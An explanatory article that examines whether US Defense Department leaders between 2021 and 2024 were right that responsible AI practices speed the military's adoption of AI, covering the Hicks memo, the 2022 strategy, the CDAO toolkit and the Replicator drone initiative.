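# Biden-era Pentagon leaders' claim that responsible AI speeds military adoption of AI

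## The 2021 Hicks memo and the dispute over speed

Between 2021 and 2024, the leaders of the US Department of Defense argued that making artificial intelligence (AI) trustworthy would help the military put it to use sooner. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, made this argument, as did Craig Martell and his successor Radha Plumb, who ran the department's AI office under her. Lloyd Austin, the secretary of defense, made a more modest version of the claim. They used the term "responsible AI" to mean designing, testing, deploying and using AI so that it follows the department's ethical principles and people can trust it.

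All four served under President Joe Biden. Austin took office in January 2021 and Hicks, as the department's second in command, in February; both stayed until January 2025. The AI office is younger. In early 2021 the work belonged to the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), which the department had founded in 2018 to speed up the delivery of AI. Hicks ordered a successor on 8 December 2021, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The successor was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, and the initials CDAO stand for both the officer and the office, which began initial operations on 1 February 2022. Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft, took the post in mid-2022. Plumb followed him in April 2024 and left with the administration. (Since 2025 the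 Trump administration has called the department the Department of War.)

### The objection about speed

Hicks and her colleagues were responding to the worry that ethics takes time. Legal reviews and extra testing can delay a system, and documentation takes engineers away from other work. A rival that skips those steps may field its systems first. The rival they had in mind was China, whose leaders aimed to achieve global dominance in AI by 2030. At a conference in July 2021, Senator Mark Warner warned that in many areas Chinese firms were already launching products ahead of all their Western competitors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

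At the same conference, Austin conceded that evaluating the legal and ethical side of new technology "can take time" (*SecDef Austin Commits US To 'Responsible AI'*, Breaking Defense, 2021). Some of his own officials went further. *Austin: AI Is Crucial for Military* (Losey, 2021) reported that senior Pentagon figures had repeatedly declined to accept restrictions on what AI may decide, even in lethal action, and that officials feared any constraint might keep the United States from matching its rivals. That complaint is somewhat different from the argument about responsible AI and speed, which was mostly about the delay that testing causes. A ban on a certain use takes a capability away for as long as the ban lasts.

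The effect of responsible AI on speed also depends on what else was slowing the department. Austin complained of a "culture of risk aversion" and a "sluggish pace of acquisition", Federal News Network reported. In *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS, Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also cited talent shortages and a lack of usable data. If a system is waiting for data or a contract, a concurrent ethics review adds little delay, and dropping it saves little time. But trust alone will not get the system into use either.

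### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

Two answers to the objection are easily confused. The weaker is that responsible AI need not slow the military's adoption of AI, and the stronger is that it speeds adoption up.

In a hypothetical case, checks add three months to the development of a targeting aid. If units would have used the aid immediately without the checks, the department has lost three months. The weaker claim then holds only if the team could have run the checks while waiting for something else, or if the three months made no military difference. If units would instead have left an unchecked aid unused for a year, the checks have saved nine months, and the stronger claim holds for that system.

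So a program that did all its checks and still met its schedule would support the weaker claim but not the stronger one. The stronger claim needs a comparison with what would have happened without the checks, and a reason to think they save more time than they take. In the invented case, the checks save time in adoption (actual, continuing use) rather than in fielding (delivering a working system to the units that will use it). Checks can bring the fielding date forward only in narrower circumstances, such as when they catch a fault that would have forced expensive rework or supply proof that the system needed anyway.

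Gregory Allen, a former JAIC strategy director, said in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon reaches important waypoint in long journey toward adopting ‘responsible AI’* that the department generally lacked mature procedures for showing that an AI system met its standards for mission-critical and safety-critical functions. He argued that a shortage of testing capacity could therefore delay promising systems, and that spending money on testing early would prevent those delays. His argument supports the stronger claim, but only for testing and not for the rest of responsible AI.

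Jane Pinelis, the department's chief of AI assurance, took a different position in the same month, June 2022. She said the United States did not need to be the fastest, only "fast enough", and that it needed to be better. She still called the responsible AI guidelines an advantage over adversaries. Her position fits the weaker claim if "fast" means fast enough, but it does not support the stronger claim, because it allows that a less careful rival may adopt AI first.

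### The AI Ethical Principles

The principles behind all this are older than the Biden administration. The Defense Innovation Board, an advisory committee of technology experts, proposed them in October 2019, and the department adopted them on 21 February 2020, during Donald Trump's first term. Hicks restated all five in her memo of 26 May 2021, *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021). AI is to be:

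- responsible: personnel use appropriate judgment and care, and they remain answerable for how they develop, deploy and use AI;
- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias;
- traceable: the relevant people understand the technology, and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation;
- reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service;
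- governable: engineers build systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can disengage or switch off a system that misbehaves.

Pathfinder, one of the projects that Austin liked to cite, combines data from military, commercial and government sensors in real time to detect threats in the air. Under the governable principle, its engineers would need a way to notice if the software began, for example, to flag airliners as hostile, and its operators would need a way to shut it off and carry on without it. Under the reliable principle, a version that had passed its tests over one region would need new tests before commanders used it outside its defined uses. Each of these steps takes time before the system enters service, but it might also be the reason an air-defense officer is willing to act on what the screen shows.

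### What Hicks ordered in May 2021

Hicks addressed the memo to the department's senior leaders, the combatant commanders and the heads of its agencies. It covered AI of any scale, from autonomous weapons to office software. She laid down six tenets for putting the principles into practice:

1. Governance: structures for oversight and accountability, both across the department and in each of its components, with clear policies and incentives.
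2. Warfighter trust: education and training, together with a framework for test and evaluation, the checks that show whether a system works, is safe and suits its users. The framework was to include real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. Product and acquisition lifecycle: tools, policies and guidance for applying responsible AI from development through purchase and use, on the basis of systems engineering and risk management.
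4. Requirements validation: responsible AI as part of the formal requirements that a new AI system has to meet.
5. Responsible AI ecosystem: cooperation with universities, industry, other agencies and allies, and work on international norms.
6. Workforce: recruiting, training and keeping people who know how to do all this.

To carry this out, she created a Responsible AI Working Council under the JAIC's director. The military departments, the Joint Staff, Special Operations Command, the general counsel, the inspector general, the chief operational tester and about ten other offices each had to send a colonel, a Navy captain or a civilian of equivalent rank. The JAIC had already been running a responsible AI subcommittee since March 2020, with about 50 members who met monthly, according to Defense One's *DoD Outlines Tenets of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*.

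The memo set a tight timetable. Offices had 14 days to name their representatives, and the JAIC then had 30 days to train them. The council had to give Hicks a report on acquisition within 120 days and a talent plan by 1 October. Its main task was to write a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway (the Pathway), with specific actions, timelines and, where applicable, metrics. A first version was due in 90 days, on 24 August 2021, and the final one in 150 days, on 23 October.

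Hicks gave several reasons for the effort. She wrote that a trusted ecosystem improves military capability and "builds confidence with end-users, warfighters, and the American public". She also wrote that American leadership in military ethics and AI safety reflects the nation's values, encourages other countries to follow and strengthens partnerships. At the end, she called applying responsible AI essential to military advantage. She did not write anywhere in the three-page memo that responsible AI would get AI into service sooner.

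Hicks used the word "accelerate" twice, both times about the adoption of responsible AI. She wanted incentives that would spread the practice within the department, and she wanted the council to spread it "at scale". A quick reader could mistake this for the stronger claim that responsible AI accelerates the adoption of AI. But a department could spread the practice quickly and field its systems more slowly as a result, by extending reviews to hundreds of projects that had not been reviewed before. The memo does contain a premise that the stronger claim would later depend on, that users must have confidence in a system.

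Hicks moved closer to the stronger claim four weeks later. On 22 June 2021, she told a department symposium that bringing AI into the military "is about trust" and that responsible AI is the foundation of that trust. According to the Department of Defense's *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, she said operators must trust the outputs, commanders must trust the legal, ethical and moral foundations, and the public must trust the values that go into each application. This comes close to saying that more trust means faster adoption, but in the same speech she proposed other measures to speed adoption. Her new AI and Data Acceleration initiative would send data teams to all 11 combatant commands, followed by visiting AI experts, and would use a series of exercises to find out what was keeping the department from scaling up AI. The department would then upgrade its networks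 and remove policy barriers.

### Austin's statement

Austin gave the best-known version of the position on 13 July 2021, at the conference where Warner spoke. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to judge US competitiveness in AI, hosted the conference. Austin said responsible AI was the only kind the Pentagon did, and that the department would not cut corners on safety, security or ethics. He gave its watchwords as responsibility and results, and said he did not believe "for a minute" that it had to sacrifice one for the other.

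That is the weaker claim almost word for word. Austin leaned toward the stronger claim when he said that the department saw no need to choose between advanced technology and American values, and added, "we don't believe doing so would work". The department's own news service reported the remark in *Ethics Key to DoD AI Development* (Lopez, 2021). Austin did not explain why a choice would fail. He may have meant that troops would refuse to use systems they distrusted, or that allies would, or only that a democracy should not fight that way. Robert Work, the commission's vice chairman and a former deputy secretary, clearly had the last of these in mind when he called the AI race at its core "a values competition". On that view, responsible AI is worth having even if it is slower.

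The "only kind" line makes the stronger claim hard to test. Austin counted more than 600 AI efforts under way, and if all of them are responsible AI by definition, the department has no other AI of its own to compare them with. The line was also more a promise than a description. In July 2021 the department had no finished plan for applying the principles, and GAO found that the department's first inventory of AI projects, from that April, left out classified work. Officials could hardly have known whether every project met the standard.

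### The missed deadline

The council met its first deadline. The JAIC briefed Hicks on a draft in late August 2021, according to FedScoop's *JAIC completes draft of AI ethics implementation guidance*, and a spokesman promised the final document on schedule, but it was late. In March 2022 GAO still cited the Pathway as an example of a strategy under development. On 17 May Pinelis told an audience at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, that the plan was awaiting Hicks's signature, and Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Closing in on 'Ethical' AI Implementation* (2022) described the department as still finalizing it. Hicks signed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) in June, and the department published it that month, about eight months after the date she had set. A fairly complete text may have circulated inside the Pentagon earlier, but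 no public evidence shows that the council had finished a final version in October 2021, and Pinelis's remark suggests it had not.

The delay is weak evidence against officials' promise that responsibility and speed go together, though it is awkward for them. Hicks had not told any program to stop and wait for the Pathway, and the creation of the CDAO, which absorbed the JAIC during the drafting, probably explains part of the delay. Contractors had some guidance in the meantime, issued in November 2021 by the Defense Innovation Unit, the department's link to commercial technology firms. The delay more plausibly hampered program managers inside the department, who spent those months with five broad principles and no common instructions for meeting them.

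At the Atlantic Council event, Michael Horowitz, then the department's new director of emerging capabilities policy, also said that budget support and centralized leadership would speed the adoption of AI, Defense One reported. The following month, the Pathway argued that trust would speed adoption.

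## The 2022 strategy: how trust was supposed to speed fielding

In her June 2022 foreword to the Pathway, Hicks wrote that the responsible approach "enables us to move faster". The main text also presents responsible AI as an enabler of adoption rather than a set of barriers. This was a stronger claim than Austin's a year earlier, when he promised only that the department would not have to give up results for responsibility. Hicks was predicting an effect on speed, which the department could in principle have checked.

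The strategy aimed to build trust. Hicks and her staff reasoned that without trust, troops and their leaders would not use AI effectively and the public would not support it. The CDAO later summarized this argument in its *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, in response to what it called a common objection. It wrote that responsible AI "enables warfighter trust in AI capabilities" and so brings more capability to the battlefield.

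Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers and testers find out what a system does well and badly, and document it.
2. Users who see this evidence come to trust the system as far as it deserves.
3. Because they trust it, they stop hesitating.
4. Commanders put the system to use, and keep using it, sooner than they would have otherwise.

### From evidence to trust

Testing can produce warranted trust only if the tests resemble the conditions of use and the results reach the people who will rely on the system. A battalion staff gains nothing from a test report that stays in a program office, and little from one that only engineers can read.

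Some evidence suggests that measures of this kind raise trust. *Black Box Warfare*, a study whose abstract the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *AI for Military Support*, built a replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Participants tended to distrust the AI, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the AI's advice reduced this distrust and led people to weigh the advice more thoughtfully. Such explanations fall under the traceable principle, so a responsible AI measure reduced hesitation in this case. But the experiments covered individual strike decisions, and a unit's decision to adopt a system depends on more than that.

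American officers also report more trust in AI that has safeguards. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the Army and Navy war colleges in October 2023 about AI that advises on strategic decisions. They trusted it more when it was precise, when humans kept some control and when there was outside oversight, particularly international oversight. In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko reported nearly 100 usable responses and warned that they did not represent the US military. The officers were also rating hypothetical systems and did not have to decide whether to use one.

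### From trust to use

Building trust speeds adoption only if distrust was holding users back. Some users will trust a tool that nobody has tested properly, and in that case the checks delay adoption, though they may still prevent a disaster. Psychologists call this over-reliance automation bias. They call the opposite, rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine, algorithm aversion.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, explain that officers might be prone to the first because the need for fast decisions could lead them to delegate to a system even when they know it makes errors. Horowitz is the official who spoke about adoption at the Atlantic Council in 2022. The paper also cites a case of aversion from 1988, when the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification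 and shot the plane down.

To see which bias was more common, the researchers gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task, with advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries. The cadets' trust was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched how reliable the advice was. The researchers suspect that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, though they say they cannot prove it. If they are right, training users might do as much for adoption as documenting the software, and the Pathway included both.

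Israel's use of Lavender, an AI system that suggested human targets in Gaza, is a disputed case of over-reliance. A reader of Schneier's post quoted *Black Box Warfare* on reports that many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of such haste are probably wrong, and say Israel's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

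Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people made more automation errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A good test record could therefore lead users to trust a system more than is warranted and become complacent. That might well speed adoption, but it would not be the kind of trust Hicks wanted.

Even a commander who trusts a system the right amount needs a network to run it on, people who know how to operate it and permission to use it. Getting permission may take longer than the commander's hesitation would have. Long waits were a real possibility, since the CDAO described AI skills, including ethics, as in high demand and short supply in a July 2022 fact sheet, especially for work that combines AI with test and evaluation.

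### Failures caught early

Responsible AI might also save time by catching faults early, when they are easier to fix. This could speed fielding as well as adoption, even if users' attitudes don't change. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a guidebook for testing during development, includes calibrated trust and adherence to responsible AI policies among the things to test in order to "avoid costly rework". Gregory Allen made the same argument for spending on testing early.

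A hypothetical example shows how much time the checks can take before they stop saving time overall. Suppose a system needs 12 months of development and then faces an operational test, a trial under realistic conditions. It has a 40% chance of failing, and a failure would add 10 months of repairs and retesting. The expected time is 12 + 0.40 × 10 = 16 months.

Suppose the team adds checks that cut the risk of failure from 40% to 15%. If the checks take 2 months, the expected time is 12 + 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 15.5 months, half a month less than without them. If they take 3 months, the expected time is 16.5 months, half a month more than without them. The break-even point is the reduction in risk multiplied by the delay a failure causes, or (0.40 − 0.15) × 10 = 2.5 months. Checks that the team runs while the project is waiting anyway do not count toward that limit.

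These are averages, and a program manager may care more about meeting a deadline. Without the checks, the system has a 60% chance of avoiding the ten-month setback and being ready in month 12. The two-month checks raise the chance of avoiding the setback to 85%, but the system then can't be ready before month 14. A manager who has promised delivery in month 13 therefore has a reason to skip the checks, even if they would save the department time over many projects.

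The gain also depends on what the checks are. Trying a model on unfamiliar terrain might well reveal a fault that would have caused it to fail its operational test. A review of the project's effect on international norms probably wouldn't reveal such a fault, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

### The public, industry and allies

Hicks also expected responsible AI to win support outside the department. Matthew Johnson, the CDAO's acting chief of responsible AI, and Michael Hanna, a Navy commander in naval intelligence, later named the groups they wanted to reassure. Their slide presentation, *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024), listed the American public, allies, and the companies whose technology the department hoped to use, as well as commanders and troops.

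Public support can affect speed only if opposition can stop or delay programs, for instance through Congress, and if assurances about ethics reduce that opposition. In a spring 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 48% opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Support rose to 53% when respondents were asked to suppose that another country was developing them. So fear of a rival can raise support by 14 points without any promise of responsible use. Such a promise might also raise support, but this result isn't evidence that it does.

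Pentagon leaders hoped that allied forces with shared standards could connect their systems and trust each other's data. Johnson and Hanna reported that the CDAO had developed a version of its toolkit for NATO and was working on a collaboration with South Korea. These efforts were meant to give allies a common framework for showing that a system is safe. Such a framework saves time if an ally accepts American test evidence instead of repeating the tests, but not if the two sides spend a year agreeing on the framework. The benefit is mostly limited to coalition operations, because an American unit working alone does not need an ally's confidence to start using a system.

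### How the plan tried to limit delay

The drafters of the Pathway knew that their own measures could slow programs down, and they made several choices to prevent it.

They scaled the checks to risk, so that a tool for sorting invoices would not need the scrutiny of a weapon. The break-even formula supports this approach. If a project has only a 5% risk of a ten-month failure, checks that removed the risk would save half a month on average, so a two-month review would cause a net delay of a month and a half. But someone has to decide early which projects are risky, and that judgment can be wrong.

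They also left execution to the military services. The Army or the Navy could fit the checks into its existing procedures instead of sending every project through one central office. But this makes practice uneven, and a service may repeat work if it will not accept another's results.

The Pentagon wanted reusable test tools to spread the cost of testing over many programs. The CDAO was creating tools that would let ordinary staff draft a defensible evaluation plan, freeing the scarce experts to review and improve the drafts. Such tools help later projects more than early ones because someone has to build them first.

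Finally, the drafters counted the harm from failing to act as a risk. A reviewer who considers only what might go wrong with a new system will tend to hold it back, because nobody blames the reviewer for the harm the system would have prevented. Johnson and Hanna kept this idea in their slides, where they warned of the risks of "not innovating fast enough". The correction is sensible, but people can also use it to argue for dropping a check altogether. A program that saves time by dropping a check is practicing responsible AI less, so the time saved doesn't support the stronger claim.

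The Pathway divided this work into 64 lines of effort, grouped under the six tenets of Hicks's 2021 memo. Two of them directly concerned speed. Line 1.4.1 called on officials to work out how a possible new ethics review would affect fielding timelines, so the drafters evidently did not assume that every responsible AI measure saves time. Line 1.1.3 provided for measuring adoption, but, as in the 2021 memo, this meant adoption of responsible AI itself, which could rise while fielding slowed.

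None of the 64 lines appears to have measured time to fielding. To test Hicks's prediction, the department would have needed to know when comparable projects started, entered review and reached their users, and which checks each one went through. Line 1.4.1 came closest, but it concerned the forecast effect of one review that did not yet exist.

### The toolkit of 2023

On 14 November 2023, the CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, which turns the strategy into instructions for project teams. The CDAO's announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), called the toolkit a key deliverable of the strategy. The toolkit is a web application with a long questionnaire and a database of more than 70 tools, such as software that looks for bias in data. The CDAO called this version a minimum viable product, meaning a basic first release, and promised to keep adding to it.

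The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit*, the guide to the application, gives an example of how a team would use it. In the example, a team is trying to make an object-tracking system governable. The toolkit turns that abstract principle into features that engineers can build and test, by offering methods for estimating how competent the software is in a given case. One method measures the model's uncertainty, and another detects when an input is unlike anything in the training data.

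The CDAO's *Executive Summary* divides a project into seven stages. For each stage, a table lists the main tasks and what the team should have by the end of it.

| Stage | What the team does | What it should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Reviews similar projects and the relevant law; consults users; defines the use and the human control it needs | A senior owner for the risks, a feasibility analysis and approval to proceed |
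| 2. Ideation | Turns the military need into technical requirements; assesses and ranks risks | A risk assessment and a list of "Statements of Concern" |
| 3. Assessment | Chooses measures of success and error; examines the data; asks whether AI suits the task at all | Benchmarks and a "data card" that describes the data |
| 4. Development or acquisition | Builds or buys the system; budgets for responsible AI work; measures users' trust | Updated data, model and system cards |
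| 5. Test and evaluation | Tests the parts and the whole for performance, safety, security and resistance to attack | A security review and updated risk documents |
| 6. Integration and deployment | Runs operational tests; trains users | Procedures for incidents and audits |
| 7. Use | Monitors the system; retrains the model when necessary | A retirement plan and a record of lessons for other projects |

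The Statements of Concern link the stages. Each describes a risk or an opportunity in a sentence or two, and the CDAO asks for its estimated likelihood and impact and for ways to deal with it. A team with a vehicle detector might note that snow could hide the features the model relies on. The team would then choose how to measure the problem in the third stage and test for it in the fifth.

In its toolkit, the CDAO asks teams during development whether they have measured users' justified confidence, whether the level is acceptable and whether they can raise it. Before deployment, the CDAO tells them to evaluate whether the user training worked and to take further steps "to increase adoption and successful use". A team that follows the toolkit would at least learn whether its checks had produced the trust that the rest of the argument depends on.

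For each task, one person does the work and another is accountable for it and gives final approval, while others support them, advise them or receive the result. In a large program, the military users identify a need and a requirements owner defines what the system has to do. A program manager oversees the purchase, and engineers build the system with help from testers, lawyers and specialists in ethics and risk. On a small team, one person may fill several of these roles. A separate questionnaire from the CDAO covers harder questions of responsibility, such as who watches for misuse and who decides when to switch the system off. Settling responsibilities in advance could save time in an emergency, and perhaps also in a dispute between offices.

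The full process is a lot of work. The CDAO listed 11 responsible AI activities that a team and its vendor should budget for, from continuous monitoring to routine audits. To reduce the load, the office let people filter the questionnaire by role. It also marked the most important questions as "gates", which a team should answer before moving to the next stage, and offered a light version with little besides the gates. But each team decides how strict its gates are by setting its own thresholds.

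The CDAO described the toolkit as voluntary and without legal or policy authority, and said the questions in its risk guide were not meant as go/no-go criteria. Because the toolkit is voluntary, it neither adds a required approval nor removes an existing one. A project still needs an authority to operate, which is formal permission to run software on the department's systems. Autonomous weapons may also need a senior review under Directive 3000.09, the department's policy on autonomy in weapons. Even the open-source tools in the toolkit's database need the normal software approval before teams can use them.

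The CDAO argued that the paperwork would save at least as much time in those reviews as it took to complete. A team that had already documented its risks and tests could answer a reviewer's questions quickly. This is plausible if reviewers accept the toolkit's documents and do not ask for the same information in another format. In February 2024, Johnson and Hanna still listed reconciling the toolkit with other required documents as a future task, along with creating a version for Directive 3000.09 reviews.

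Software updates raise a related problem. The CDAO wants teams to retrain their models often enough to keep them relevant. But it also reminds them that a variant of an approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or setting have changed too much for the old approval to cover it. The variant then has to pass one review before formal development and another before fielding. If a weapon needs major changes every few months, these reviews could easily delay it longer than any hesitation among its users would.

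One of Johnson and Hanna's priorities for the toolkit was to track empirically how responsible AI influences mission success, which is a broader question than speed. The application's design did not make this easy. According to the CDAO's instructions, teams save their work by exporting it to a file on their own computers. To learn whether the checks had saved any time, the office would have had to collect those files and match them with the dates on which each system reached its users.

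## 2023 and 2024: the adoption strategy, the speeches and Replicator

On 2 November 2023, twelve days before the CDAO released its toolkit, Hicks unveiled a broader plan, the Data, Analytics and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy. Martell's office had written it to replace the department's 2018 AI strategy and 2020 data strategy, according to the Department of Defense's *DOD Releases AI Adoption Strategy* (2023). The new strategy did not replace the Pathway, so that plan for responsible AI presumably remained in force.

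In the new strategy, the CDAO stressed fast delivery and adoption at scale. Martell said his office had chosen not to pick a handful of AI capabilities for beating adversaries, because "what wins today might not win tomorrow". He wanted the department to get better at continuously deploying new ones. One of the strategy's six goals was to strengthen governance and remove policy barriers. Those aims can conflict, because a team waiting for approval may see a governance review as a barrier.

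The CDAO also set out a "hierarchy of needs" for AI: quality data, governance, analytics and metrics, assurance (evidence that a system works as intended) and responsible AI. Martell explained the idea to a House subcommittee on 22 March 2024, in a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *The Technology and AI Fight for 21st-Century Operations* (2025). He put data at the bottom, metrics next and AI on top. Metrics are needed because AI uses measurements of the past to predict the future, and a team without them can't know how well it is predicting.

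The CDAO counted responsible AI among the needs, which made it part of building AI and not just a review at the end. But when Martell told the subcommittee what had to happen faster, he named getting the data right, making it flow and working with companies sooner.

At the launch of the strategy, Hicks said that safety was critical because "unsafe systems are ineffective systems". If she was right, fielding an unsafe system early gains nothing, so the time spent making it safe is not really a delay. This is a good argument about a navigation aid that troops cannot rely on, but it is less convincing for some weapons. An attack drone that occasionally hits the wrong vehicle is unsafe, but it still destroys targets, and an army short of ammunition might want it now. Her remark supports the weaker claim, that responsible AI does not slow adoption, but it supports the stronger claim, that responsible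 AI speeds adoption, only where an unsafe system would have failed and gone back for repairs.

Hicks also described a case in which ethical rules seem to have held AI back. In 2023 the department identified more than 180 ways generative AI, which produces text and images, could be useful to it. But Hicks said most commercial AI systems were not yet mature enough to comply with the ethical rules (The Washington Times, 2024). If the department kept to those rules, responsible AI delayed the fielding of those systems until they improved. It could still have sped up adoption overall, but only if troops would have avoided the immature systems, or if early failures would have put them off better ones.

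### The speeches of 2024

On 21 February 2024, Hicks told technology and defense industry officials that the department needed "speed and safety" and that "it has to be both," Inside Defense reported. This implies the weaker claim that the two are compatible, since she would hardly have demanded both otherwise, but it gives no reason to think that safety produces speed.

Two weeks later, on 5 March, Hicks compared the United States with China at a conference of the Global National Security Institute. She said the United States led in AI because of its free and open society and its commitment to responsible use, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon official says US values will outcompete Beijing in AI*. She added that the advantage would go to whichever country used AI "better, faster, smarter and safer". The speech supports the weaker claim at most. An open society may well attract better researchers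 and companies, but it would probably still do so if the Pentagon dropped one of its test requirements.

Plumb made the stronger claim on 28 October 2024, six months after succeeding Martell. She said that better brakes make faster trains, and that choosing between being responsible and being rapid was a false choice. A driver with weak brakes has to go slowly in order to stop in time. Similarly, a commander who can shut off a misbehaving system, as the governable principle intends, may be willing to use it more widely. The comparison works better for adoption than for fielding, because engineers need time to build in the safeguards before a system is fielded.

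The next day, Hicks addressed the Responsible AI in Defense Forum in Washington. In *Remarks of Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen H. Hicks*, Hicks (2024) said the department's approach had always assumed that people would use AI, and that it would work well, only where it was "trusted and trustworthy". The 2022 strategy had the same premise, and Hicks offered little new evidence for it. She said the department's AI was "more resilient and effective than ever" but gave no figures on its use or on how long systems took to enter service.

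Martell was more cautious about generative AI than about AI in general. At the March 2024 hearing, he said it could help experts do their jobs better but was dangerous where novices used it to replace experts, because checking its output takes a lot of mental effort. Representative Matt Gaetz replied that he had seen many novices perform like experts with these tools, and that he had used one company's chatbot to catch errors made by another's. Martell said he was "totally onboard" as long as someone could check the output easily, but "very uncomfortable" if they couldn't.

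So the two men disagreed mainly about how hard checking is. Martell's position is compatible with the stronger claim, since an easy and reliable way to check output would have removed his objection to wider use. The CDAO was trying to develop such methods. In February it had hired Scale AI to build benchmark tests for large language models. The company said its testing would enable the models' adoption on secure networks, though it had a commercial interest in saying so.

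Martell urged speed on other kinds of AI. He told the subcommittee that "faster has to happen" and described software engineers who sat next to troops and delivered changes within days. He presented this as a way to deliver value quickly, though it probably also builds trust, because users see their complaints fixed.

Horowitz, whose office handled policy on autonomous weapons, made the weaker claim, speaking of both trust and speed without saying that one caused the other. In early 2024 he told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that the administration had launched initiatives at every stage from research to fielding and that they were starting to produce results. He also said that the department remained focused on trust and confidence in AI, according to Clark's *DOD Increases AI Capacity Through Strategy, Alignment*. The international norms he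 promoted included appropriate testing.

Clear rules can also help developers directly. A company that knows which tests and reviews its weapon will face can design for them from the start. Without that knowledge, it may need an expensive redesign or may stay out of the market. This benefit depends on the rules being clear and stable, and it doesn't require anyone to trust the weapon more.

### Replicator and human control over weapons

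Hicks had meanwhile started an initiative that could test whether the department could be both responsible and fast. On 28 August 2023 she announced Replicator, which was to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to accept losing many of them. Hicks wanted to use these drones in the air, on the water and elsewhere to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

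Hicks promised that Replicator would follow the department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, which the department had issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. Neither version bans weapons that select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must review many new autonomous weapons. The deputy secretary, a post Hicks held at the time, can waive those reviews in cases of urgent military need.

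Civil society groups feared that the rush to field such systems would weaken human control. Human Rights Watch and its partners in the Stop Killer Robots coalition wanted a treaty requiring "meaningful human control" and considered the directive's wording too weak. US officials have defended that wording, arguing that the right amount of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

Some of Replicator's plans gave the critics reason to worry. According to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), the department chose seven companies to supply software for autonomy and for command and control, and observers thought the initiative could lead to swarming, in which drones coordinate with one another without human direction. The service still listed Replicator's consistency with the ethical principles and Directive 3000.09 as an open issue in January 2026.

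The department replied that people would stay accountable. Hicks said in her March 2024 speech that "we always have a human responsible for the use of force". The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) coordinated Replicator, and its deputy director, Aditi Kumar, had said in February that various weapons no longer needed a human in the loop, but that policy required human judgment in deploying them.

This answers only part of the criticism. An officer who launches 50 drones that divide up the targets among themselves is responsible for the attack and used judgment in ordering it, but may have little control over any single strike. The critics wanted officers to have that control as well. Like the Pentagon officials who had resisted restrictions in 2021, they thought that speed and restraint conflict, but they drew the opposite conclusion.

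### How Replicator was supposed to save time

Hicks wanted to save time mainly by speeding up decisions. She and Aaron Sherman, her former speechwriter, later described the method in *Move Fast and Scale* (2026), a history of the initiative. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a military service each confirm in turn that the military needs a system, passing a memo from office to office. For Replicator, they confirmed it together on a secure call. Choosing the needs and the first systems can take one to two years, but the Replicator teams did it in under four months.

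Replicator's leaders also started from projects the services already had under way. DIU brought together the people who could remove obstacles to a project, and Hicks and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Christopher Grady, met senior leaders every quarter to resolve those that remained. Hicks insisted that doing the paperwork in parallel did not mean starting production before a design was finished.

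None of this relied on users' trust in AI. Hicks had already tried a similar approach on other programs, and she told reporters on 21 November 2023 that it could save years "by just taking the bureaucracy out" (Defense Writers Group, 2023). Her statement does not fit the stronger claim well. If removing approvals saves years, anyone who wants to add a check has to show that it differs from the approvals that wasted time. Running a test that finds a fault is different from having a third office confirm the same requirement, but a program manager in a hurry may not see the difference.

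At the same meeting, Hicks told reporters that the test of success was whether the department would field thousands of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, or by August 2025 at the latest.

### How many systems arrived

Replicator started quickly. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, and troops received the first deliveries in May 2024, about nine months after the announcement. The systems the department named publicly included small reconnaissance drones and the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that Ukraine was already using. In November 2024 the department announced a second group, with more emphasis on software that would let different systems work together. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command (2024) repeated the goal of fielding multiple thousands of systems by August 2025, and Hicks said in January 2025, as she was leaving office, that the initiative was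 on track.

By the summer of 2025 the military had received hundreds of drones. T.S. Allen, who had directed this part of Replicator at DIU, said his team had supplied "hundreds of drones to warfighters" between late 2023 and his departure, with thousands more on contract, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Maher (2025) reported in *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* that Allen still considered the effort a success and said the goal had been on track when he left.

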